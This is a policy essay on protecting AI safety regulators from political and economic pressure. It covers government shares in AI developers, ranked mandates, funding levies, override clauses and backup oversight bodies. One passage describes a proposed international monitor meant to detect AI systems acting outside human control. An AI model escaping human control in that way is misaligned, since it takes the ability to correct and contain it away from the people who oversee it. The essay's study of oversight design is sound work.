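In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake and had proposed that other American developers do the same, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Trump had said in June that he was exploring ways to give the public a share in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies hand over half their shares, arguing that they had built their models on the public's creative work. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

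The US government already holds shares in Intel, GlobalFoundries and US Steel, part of what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) calls a "rapidly growing portfolio." *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) points out that a stake in an AI developer would raise questions about regulatory conflicts. Zuckerman suspects that the prospect of protection from regulation partly attracts the companies.

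Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and its shares fall by 10% when a regulator blocks a model. A government with 5% of the shares loses $5 billion. But if it taxes profits at 21% and the fall reflects $100 billion in lost after-tax profits, it also loses around $27 billion in future tax. The government would have more than five times as much at stake through taxes as through its shares, and it had that tax interest before it owned any shares. Owning shares could still change how officials behave, because the share price falls the same day, while the lost tax is spread over many years. The shares would also matter more if the developer made no profit and so paid little tax.

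Ireland depends on a few companies for much of its tax revenue. About ten pay more than half of its corporation tax, and its data protection regulator supervises several large American technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. In a case about Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, the Irish regulator proposed ordering a halt without a fine, which it argued would be disproportionate. The other European regulators overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion in 2023. There is no evidence that tax revenue influenced the Irish regulator, but regulators from countries with less at stake were stricter.

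A government that owned shares in an AI developer would probably begin by asking to see the regulator's findings before anyone else does. The US Commerce Department holds the government's Intel shares and also houses the center that tests AI models. If it held shares in an AI developer as well, the same secretary would be responsible for the value of the investment and for the tests that could reduce it. Armed forces that relied on a developer's model would have a similar reason to ask for early warning of a ban, and could object in secret.

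This route doesn't always lead to leniency. The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI came the same month Trump talked about a public share in AI companies, so security worries evidently outweighed the companies' commercial interests, at least for a few weeks.

### How far this resembles fiscal dominance

Under fiscal dominance, a government gets cheap loans now and inflation later. A government that owns part of an AI company, or depends on the taxes it pays, would similarly gain at once from a lenient decision and leave any accident to a later government.

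The comparison with central banks is weaker here, because a government depends less on an AI regulator's decisions. The German government in 1922 could not have paid its bills if the Reichsbank had stopped buying its debt, but no government would run out of money because a regulator blocked one model. In the example above, the US government loses about $32 billion once, while an interest rate one percentage point higher would eventually cost it around $290 billion every year. Sanders's proposal would narrow this gap, because the government's half of the shares would lose $50 billion in the same 10% fall.

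A heavily indebted government that presses for low interest rates benefits from any inflation that results, because inflation shrinks the real value of its debt. An AI accident would bring no such benefit, and a government that owned shares in the developer would lose some of their value. Owning shares would therefore give a government a small reason for caution that the indebted government lacks.

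The AI case is worse in other ways. A government can see early from rising prices and bond yields that its policy is going wrong. Investors in an AI company might well bid up its shares after a lenient decision, and any resulting accident might come without warning or never come. An AI regulator also rules on particular companies, so a government with shares in OpenAI but none in Anthropic would have a reason to be lenient with OpenAI and strict with Anthropic.

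### When a crisis strengthens the regulator

Crises have also produced stronger regulators. In May 1933, after the 1929 crash, Congress required companies to disclose their finances when they sold shares to the public, and a year later it created the Securities and Exchange Commission to police the markets. In 1935 it removed the Treasury secretary from the Federal Reserve's board, which made the Fed more independent during the Depression. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened supervision of large financial companies, and regulators from many countries agreed on the Basel III rules, which made banks hold more capital.

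The Depression also weakened some rules. In June 1933, less than a month after the first securities law, Congress exempted industries from the antitrust laws if they adopted approved codes of conduct, hoping to stop prices and wages from falling. The Supreme Court struck the scheme down in 1935. Voters blamed bankers and stockbrokers for the crash, so Congress regulated them more strictly, while it treated competition law as an obstacle to recovery.

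An economic crisis could strengthen AI regulation or leave it unchanged, depending on the cause. If AI shares collapsed because investors had paid too much, Congress would probably respond with laws about lending and accounting, as it did after the technology bubble burst in 2000 and accounting scandals followed at companies such as Enron. A 2002 law created a body to inspect the auditors of public companies, but it did not address whether the technology was safe. A serious AI accident would be much more likely to produce a stronger AI regulator, particularly if it also caused the slump.

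Help of this kind tends to arrive late and can fade. The first securities law came three and a half years after the crash, and Dodd-Frank came nearly two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In both cases the presidency had changed parties in between. An AI institute with a one-year budget might not last that long. Mehta notes that in 2023 American regulators tightened the process for putting large financial companies under special supervision, and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse this.

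A slump might help oversight bodies more directly. Developers with less money would train fewer new models, giving testers time to catch up, and some engineers who lost their jobs might join an institute if it could still hire. Companies would also have less to spend on lobbying, but they wouldn't necessarily lobby less. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac pressed their regulator hard in 2007 as the mortgage market collapsed.

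Existing models would remain available even if developers released fewer new ones. The Bank of England warns about models that anyone can download, which could be cheaper to run than commercial ones and whose safeguards are easier to remove. In a slump, customers trying to save money would have more reason to switch to these models, and an institute that depends on agreements with a few large developers would have little influence over how people use them.

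## Rules for mandate, appointments, money and emergencies

A legislature can decide before a slump how ministers must ask for leniency and who can refuse it, even though it can't stop them from wanting it. Rules that shield an oversight body from politicians also shield its bad officials and its mistakes. Some of these rules would work in Britain or the EU but not for an American AI regulator, because *Trump v. Slaughter* lets a president dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will.

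### One goal ranked first

Brazil's 2021 central bank law puts stable prices first and employment second, while Argentina's 2012 central bank charter listed several goals and tied them all to government policy. Like Brazil's law, an AI regulator's mandate might rank its goals, putting reducing the risk of large-scale harm from frontier models first and keeping companies' costs low second, to be pursued only where it doesn't compromise the first. Britain's Parliament did something similar for its financial regulators in 2023, when it added growth and competitiveness to their goals but ranked them below the existing ones. If a minister writes to a regulator with such a mandate about growth, the regulator can offer faster paperwork and still refuse to shorten a safety test.

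Regulators already lean toward delay because the public blames them for accidents but seldom for a medicine that arrives a year late. A ranked goal would push them further, which would hurt people whom a delayed model would have helped. For much the same reason, Rogoff did not want a central banker who cared only about inflation.

Wilkins (2026), an outside member of the Bank of England's financial stability committee, notes in *Central Bank Independence* that success in preventing financial crises is hard to demonstrate because nobody sees the crises that did not occur. The same is true of AI accidents, so a regulator with a ranked safety goal could claim success every year whatever it did.

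Ministers could narrow this gap by publishing the acceptable level of risk each year. They might state, for instance, how much help with a biological weapon a model may give a novice before its developer has to add safeguards. This would keep the regulator from gradually demanding zero risk, though ministers and testers would argue about what the threshold meant.

### A date for test results

The law could also require an AI safety institute to publish its results within, say, 30 days of a model's release. A missing report would then be as obvious as a missing unemployment figure, and an order like the one that silenced the US center in June 2026 would be illegal.

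*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secrecy rule for developers' own records that would also suit oversight bodies. Officials may classify a record's contents but never its existence, and anyone who withholds something must give a reason and a time limit. The paper also borrows from medicine the practice of writing down what counts as a pass before a trial begins. If an institute published its list of tests before a model arrived, it could not quietly drop any that the model failed.

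Deadlines encourage shallow work, though. If four developers released models in the same month, a small staff would have to test all of them less thoroughly, and a developer might time its release to exploit this. The law could let the institute meet the deadline by publishing a list of what it had not yet tested. A bigger worry is that, as long as testing is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad report on day 30 can decline to hand over the model. A strict duty to publish therefore probably requires a legal power to obtain models.

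### Terms and qualifications

Staggered terms delay a new president's control of the board, and the delay depends on the number of members and the length of their terms. If seven members serve seven years each and one term ends every year, a president who serves four years gets a majority only in the fourth. With five members and five-year terms, the majority comes in the third. Longer terms are a bigger problem in AI than in banking, because someone chosen in 2026 for knowing that year's models might be badly out of date by 2033. They also leave a new government with members its opponents picked, and a government that campaigned on changing AI policy would have a fair complaint. That complaint is weaker if the members only test models and apply a level of risk that ministers set.

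Qualifications are also hard to set. Hungary barred people who had recently held political office from its Fiscal Council, and the obvious equivalent would be to bar recent employees of AI developers. But that would exclude many of the people who have trained a frontier model. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a supervisor's staff will often have worked for a developer, or will later. They settle for requiring staff to declare their interests and to wait before moving to a company the supervisor has checked.

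A recusal rule might achieve most of what a ban on appointing former AI company employees would. A former Anthropic researcher, for example, could run an institute but would take no part in decisions about Anthropic for two years. The White House removed Collin Burns from the US center after four days. A recusal rule might not have prevented that, but it would have weakened the most respectable argument for removing him.

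### Removal and the acting head

The Latvian case supports separate rules for suspending and removing an official. A judge could approve a suspension on evidence short of proof, and it would end after 90 days unless the judge extended it. Removal would require written charges, proof and a hearing before people the government had not picked. Unless suspended, the official would stay in office until the case ended. The American laws protecting Lisa Cook and Rebecca Slaughter left it to judges to decide whether an official stays in office during the case.

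This rule would protect an honest but incompetent official, possibly for years. In the United States, probably only a body that tests and publishes could keep it after *Slaughter*.

The United States has had particular trouble settling who runs an agency after its head leaves. Under the law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices how banks and lenders treat customers, the deputy director serves as acting director when the director is absent. When the director resigned in November 2017, his deputy, Leandra English, claimed the job. President Trump gave it to his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, under a general law on vacancies, and a federal judge let the choice stand. English dropped her appeal the next year.

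A law for an AI body would therefore have to say that only the deputy may serve as acting head, and the deputy should be a career official, like the one who kept the Bureau of Labor Statistics running in 2025. The law could also limit what an acting head may do. In July 2026 a judge froze a plan for mass layoffs at the consumer bureau until the Senate confirms a permanent director, as Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*. The order put into effect an agreement between the bureau and its staff union. A statute could go further and bar any acting head from dismissing staff in bulk, repealing rules or turning down money. But senators who liked the old policies would then have a reason to leave the post empty.

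### Money that nobody asked for

When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it tried to protect the bureau's funding by not making it depend on a yearly vote. The director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve has to transfer that amount.

In February 2025 the bureau's acting head turned down one quarter's funding. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress then attacked this arrangement in two more ways. In July Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Late in 2025 the administration argued that the bureau could draw only on the Fed's "combined earnings" and that there were none, because the Fed had been paying out more in interest than it took in since 2022. This theory almost closed the bureau, according to Law360's *Ore.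 Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

The states sued in December 2025. In September 2026, a federal court in Oregon ruled that the refusal to request money had been unlawful and unconstitutional, and that the new acting head, Mark Paoletta, had to request what the bureau needed (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*, 2026). Two other judges had reached similar decisions, and the administration had suspended the policy by then (Berry, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*, 2026).

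In a separate dispute over staff, an appeals court in June blocked the dismissal of nearly two-thirds of the CFPB's workforce (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* puts the planned cut at about half of the remaining staff and describes the ruling more cautiously, as a refusal to let the layoffs go ahead until a lower court had reviewed them.

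The bureau survived, but an official chosen by the president nearly closed it without a vote in Congress, and it took a union and a coalition of states to stop him. The states were defending a bureau that, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, had returned $21 billion to consumers in 15 years. An AI safety institute does not return money to consumers, so it might struggle to find 22 attorneys general willing to sue for it.

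An AI law could make the transfer automatic. The treasury would pay a fixed sum on a fixed date whether or not anyone requested it, and the law would name who could sue if the money did not arrive. The sum should not depend on something like the Fed's earnings, which can disappear in a bad year. A hostile head of the oversight body could still leave the money unspent.

The objection to this is that a legislature needs some way to punish an agency that behaves badly, and its main way is to control the agency's money. Two Supreme Court justices made roughly this argument in 2024, when the majority upheld the bureau's funding. Fixing the amount for five years at a time would be a reasonable compromise. The legislature would still set the budget, but it could not threaten to cut it every year, and in most countries there would be at least one election before the next decision.

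### New York's charge on developers

New York has chosen a levy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services.

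The bill text from the New York State Senate requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to pay all of the office's running costs in proportional shares, but it does not specify what the shares are proportional to. A developer that fails to pay on time may also owe a penalty equal to its share. The department already charged other licensed financial companies for supervising them when it proposed charging cryptocurrency firms, according to Banking Dive.

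The office, called DIGIT, hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, a deputy director who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened registration for developers on 10 November, and a week later the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a governor who wanted to protect a local employer could tell the office to be lenient but could not tell the attorney general to drop a case.

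In other ways the office has little protection. It reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor nominates, and its head has no fixed term. Even with the levy, it depends on the legislature, because New York's constitution requires an appropriation for any payment from state funds. OFHEO, which supervised Fannie Mae, also had a levy but needed appropriations to spend it.

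The office collects reports from developers but does not have to test their models. From 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that combines and anonymizes the details of individual incidents, but the law does not require it to publish the report. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that pays the levy, $3 million is at most 0.6% of revenue.

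### What a slump does to a levy

New York's levy is set to cover the office's costs, so a slump would not directly shrink the office's income. The developers would pay the same total from lower revenue. If some developers' revenue fell below $500 million, the others would have to pay more, just as they were asking for relief.

A levy set as a share of revenue has the opposite problem. Suppose developers earn $200 billion a year and pay 0.05% of it, which provides the oversight body's whole budget of $100 million. Revenue then falls by half, stays there for three years, and recovers. The table compares a plain levy with one that takes 0.05% of average revenue over the current and previous two years. The last column assumes the body started with a reserve of one year's budget.

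| Year | Revenue | Plain levy | Averaged levy | Reserve left under the averaged levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $50 million | $83 million | $83 million |
| 2 | $100 billion | $50 million | $67 million | $50 million |
| 3 | $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |
| 4 | $200 billion | $100 million | $67 million | $33 million short |
| 5 | $200 billion | $100 million | $83 million | $50 million short |

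Over the three bad years, the plain levy falls $150 million short, which would empty the reserve by the end of the second year. The averaged levy falls $100 million short, which the reserve covers exactly. But averaging only moves the other $50 million of the shortfall into the two years after the slump, when the body has no reserve left. Raising the rate to 0.075% in the fourth year and 0.06% in the fifth would close that gap, and by then developers could afford it. The law would have to schedule those increases in advance, because few legislatures would choose to raise a charge on an industry that had just recovered.

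An extra charge of a tenth of the levy would take ten years to build a $100 million reserve, so the reserve would be nearly empty in a 2028 slump unless the government or the developers paid most of it at the start. The legislature might also take the money. From the early 1990s Congress diverted roughly $1 billion in patent fees from the US patent office to other purposes. A reserve would be safer in a trust that could pay out only to the oversight body, but a legislature that wanted the money could change the trust's terms.

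A levy gives its payers influence too. Drug companies have paid fees toward the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, and every five years the agency negotiates with the industry over how fast it will work before Congress renews the fees. The agency may collect the fees only if Congress also provides a minimum sum from general taxes, so a government can't quietly replace public money with the industry's. A law creating an AI levy could include the same protection, and could fix the rate so that the regulator never had to bargain over it.

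An endowment would avoid both the yearly vote and the dependence on developers. At a return of 4%, a budget of $100 million needs a fund of $2.5 billion. Britain gave its innovation agency, Nesta, £250 million from the National Lottery in 1998. When ministers abolished many public bodies after 2010, Nesta became a charity and kept its endowment. But Nesta funds and studies innovation, and nobody had much reason to want to silence it. A fund of $2.5 billion would also be a more obvious target for a finance minister looking for savings than a budget of $100 million a year. A small safety institute that costs $15 million a year would need a fund of only $375 million, which is more plausible.

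### Override clauses

Giving an oversight body money and secure posts doesn't help an elected government in a genuine emergency. An override clause lets elected leaders overrule an independent body, but only openly, for a limited time and by a set procedure. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, Susanne Lohmann (1992) worked out why a country might want one.

Lohmann starts from Rogoff's inflation-averse official, who does too little about a big slump. In her model the government can overrule the official, but only by accepting a loss that everybody knows in advance. In ordinary times the government would not accept that loss, so the official sets policy freely. In a severe slump the official foresees that the government would overrule, and gives way just enough that overruling is no longer worth the loss.

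The earlier example, with an official whose λ is 0.1, shows how this works. In the table, the penalty for overruling the official is 5, in the same units as the example's losses. Expected inflation stays at 0.4%, although people would expect slightly more.

| Fall in output | Inflation the government would choose | Inflation the official prefers | Inflation the official allows |
|---|---|---|---|
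| None | 1.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 6% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 1.3% | 3.0% |

If the cost of overruling the official were below about 1.7, the government would gain by doing so even without a slump, and the official would have no real independence. If the cost were very high, the official would stick to 1.3% even in a disastrous slump. Lohmann concluded that the best cost is somewhere in between. In her model the government never uses its power, because the official always gives way first.

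New Zealand and the United Kingdom have both passed laws that let the government temporarily override the central bank on monetary policy. New Zealand's 1989 act let the government issue a formal order replacing the bank's goal of price stability with a different one for up to twelve months at a time. The government had to publish the order and present it to parliament. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy when "extreme economic circumstances" and the public interest require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case.

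Canada's clause came out of a scandal. James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept money tight in the late 1950s while unemployment was high. The government first said that monetary policy was the bank's responsibility, then in 1961 asked him to resign. He refused, and the government introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. The House of Commons passed it, but the Senate rejected it, and Coyne resigned the next day. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the public understanding that the government could overrule him only by a formal instruction. Since 1967, a finance minister who wants to overrule the bank has had to consult the governor first, then issue a specific written directive that covers a stated period and appears in the official gazette.

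No government in the three countries has ever used its clause, as Lohmann's model predicts. But the same would be true if the clauses had no effect and ministers got what they wanted through private pressure. The Canadian clause does at least make clear who is responsible, because a finance minister who dislikes the interest rate and issues no directive has in effect accepted it.

### A draft override for AI

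An AI version could copy most of this:

1. If extreme economic circumstances require it, a minister may direct the regulator in writing to lift a restriction on a named model or to suspend a named requirement.
2. The minister publishes the direction, the reasons and the regulator's reply on the day the direction takes effect.
3. The direction lapses after 28 days unless the legislature approves it, and after 90 days in any case.
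4. The minister may not use a direction to delay, change or withhold test results, or to touch the regulator's staff, budget or incident reports.
5. The direction may not cover the release of a model that anyone can download.
6. If a minister or official asks for leniency in any other way, the regulator publishes the request.
7. Within six months of the direction's end, reviewers from outside the government publish an account of what happened.

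The fourth rule matters most, because without test results neither the legislature nor the public can judge whether the override was reasonable. The fifth is needed because a time limit doesn't help when a decision can't be reversed. After 90 days, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back copies on other people's machines. The seventh comes from Wilkins, who wants central banks to use emergency tools only with a public rationale, rules for escalation, an exit plan and outside reviews afterwards.

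The draft's main weakness is that overruling an AI regulator might do a government little harm, since investors might welcome it. Any political damage would have to come from publication and the vote. The law could add a stronger deterrent by making the treasury pay for any harm a model caused while the override allowed it on the market. Finance ministries would then have a reason to object, though governments tend to ignore liabilities they may never have to pay.

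Temporary powers also tend to last. Congress set some of the surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then renewed them repeatedly until several lapsed in 2020. A legislature under pressure could likewise keep renewing an AI override every 90 days, though it would at least have to vote in public each time.

Lohmann's model also implies that the regulator may give way before any minister signs anything. Everybody can see a concession on interest rates, but a regulator's decision not to open an investigation leaves no trace. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have supervisors record their decisions not to act and have those decisions reviewed. Mehta borrows another device from bank regulation, "guided discretion." The authorities publish an indicator that suggests how strict the safeguards should be. They may depart from it but must address it publicly, so a regulator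 that relaxed its rules in a recession while the indicator was rising would have to explain why.

An emergency may also call for stopping a model quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast appeal for the developer. Mehta proposes that working groups agree beforehand on immediate steps, such as isolating a network or cutting off access, and on who is responsible for them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had neither this kind of emergency stop nor a plan agreed in advance, and it used export controls on Anthropic's model.

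In the United States, a president can already tell most regulators what to do, so an override clause would add no power. It would only require the president to make the instruction public. Congress can probably impose this requirement, but a president might argue that it interferes with his control of the executive branch, and no court has decided the question for a body like this.

### Backups

If a national body fails, others may be able to carry on part of its work. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

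New York's law lets its office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least about as strict. Developers who follow the federal rule must still send the office copies of their reports. If the federal rule becomes weaker, the office must withdraw its acceptance and the state's requirement applies again, so a president could not end incident reporting in New York by relaxing the federal rule.

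A president could challenge the state laws themselves. In December 2025 Trump ordered a litigation task force for that purpose, and in September 2026 a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. States have less money for lawyers than the federal government does, but they could make themselves harder to defeat one at a time by sharing information. In an article on the legal site Lawfare, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Keshav Narayan (2026) points out that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential safety reports between states.

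When a national institute stops publishing, foreign institutes can still publish, as the British institute did in 2026. But they need access to the models, and the White House interrupted that access for 17 days. Private auditors don't need a government's permission to see a model, but somebody has to hire them. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars, that Andersen signed the accounts, and that both companies collapsed.

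An international monitor might need less cooperation if it relied on public evidence. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose one that would look for AI systems acting outside human control, using evidence such as conversations that users post online or unexpected network connections. They want it to be independent of developers and of any single country, and they consider steady funding from outside the industry the most valuable support it could receive. They think philanthropists could fund the monitor now.

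Philanthropic funding would spare an oversight body a vote on its budget, but much AI safety philanthropy comes from technology fortunes, which would shrink in an AI slump. Bollinger and colleagues also concede that public evidence can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because the most informative records belong to the companies.

### Who pays, and who can remove the people in charge

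Two recent proposals would put much of the work outside government altogether. The table compares them with the two public bodies described above.

| Body or proposal | Who pays | Who can remove the people in charge |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer bureau | The Federal Reserve, when the bureau's head asks | The president, at will |
| New York's AI office | Large developers, in shares that cover its costs | The state's superintendent of financial services |
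| Body proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Participating developers and investors, through a pooled fund | A majority of the other members |
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Developers, as customers | The private regulator's owners; the government controls its license |

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe their proposed body in a term sheet. It would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and the developers and funds it judges could not hold seats. No contributor could supply more than 20% of its money, and it would need two years' funding before publishing anything. It would ask developers to say who, inside and outside the company, can stop a dangerous model and how long independent checks take. It would publish which answers were good enough, but would not test models.

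The 20% limit requires at least five contributors, a consequence the term sheet does not discuss. With exactly five, each must pay the full 20%. If one withdrew, the other four would each have to supply 25%, which the limit forbids. A single unhappy developer could therefore create a funding crisis unless pension funds and other investors were also paying. Collecting two years' funding in advance would give the body time to find a replacement.

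Letting only fellow members remove a member fully protects members from removal by ministers and funders, but a bad majority could still expel the one member who disagreed. The Fed's committee made a threat of this kind in 1951, after Eccles's leak. A right to appeal to a court would help. In the United States, if the body's work counts as executive power, only private organizations can use this rule.

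The same paper also proposes more powerful supervisors, who would work inside each developer and could halt a large training run, a release or the use of AI agents outside a sealed environment. A contract would give them that authority, and the pooled fund would pay them. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a contract "binds least when it matters most," since a developer facing an expensive stop can withdraw or move the work to another country. They see the contract as a way to build expertise until a law replaces it. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

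*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government set the results it wants, such as a reasonably low accident rate, and license private companies to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy regulation from one of these companies. Hadfield, a law professor, and Clark, who works at Anthropic, expect competition to produce better methods of checking AI than a public agency could develop, and think one private regulator could serve many countries. They don't claim this system would work everywhere.

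Private regulators would not depend on a public budget, so austerity would barely affect them. A slump in AI would hurt them badly, because a handful of developers would be their only customers. A developer in trouble could also switch to the least demanding regulator. Credit rating agencies had this problem before 2008, when the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them.

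Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by auditing the private regulators against the results it requires. The public office that did the auditing could come under the same pressure in a recession as any other oversight body. A minister who wanted leniency could lower the requirements or ask the office to overlook a lax regulator. Lowering the requirements in public would be close to what the British parliamentary committee wanted, with elected leaders openly deciding how much risk to accept. Overlooking a lax regulator would be much harder to detect, so the auditing office would need the protections for money, appointments and publication even more than a body that did its own testing.
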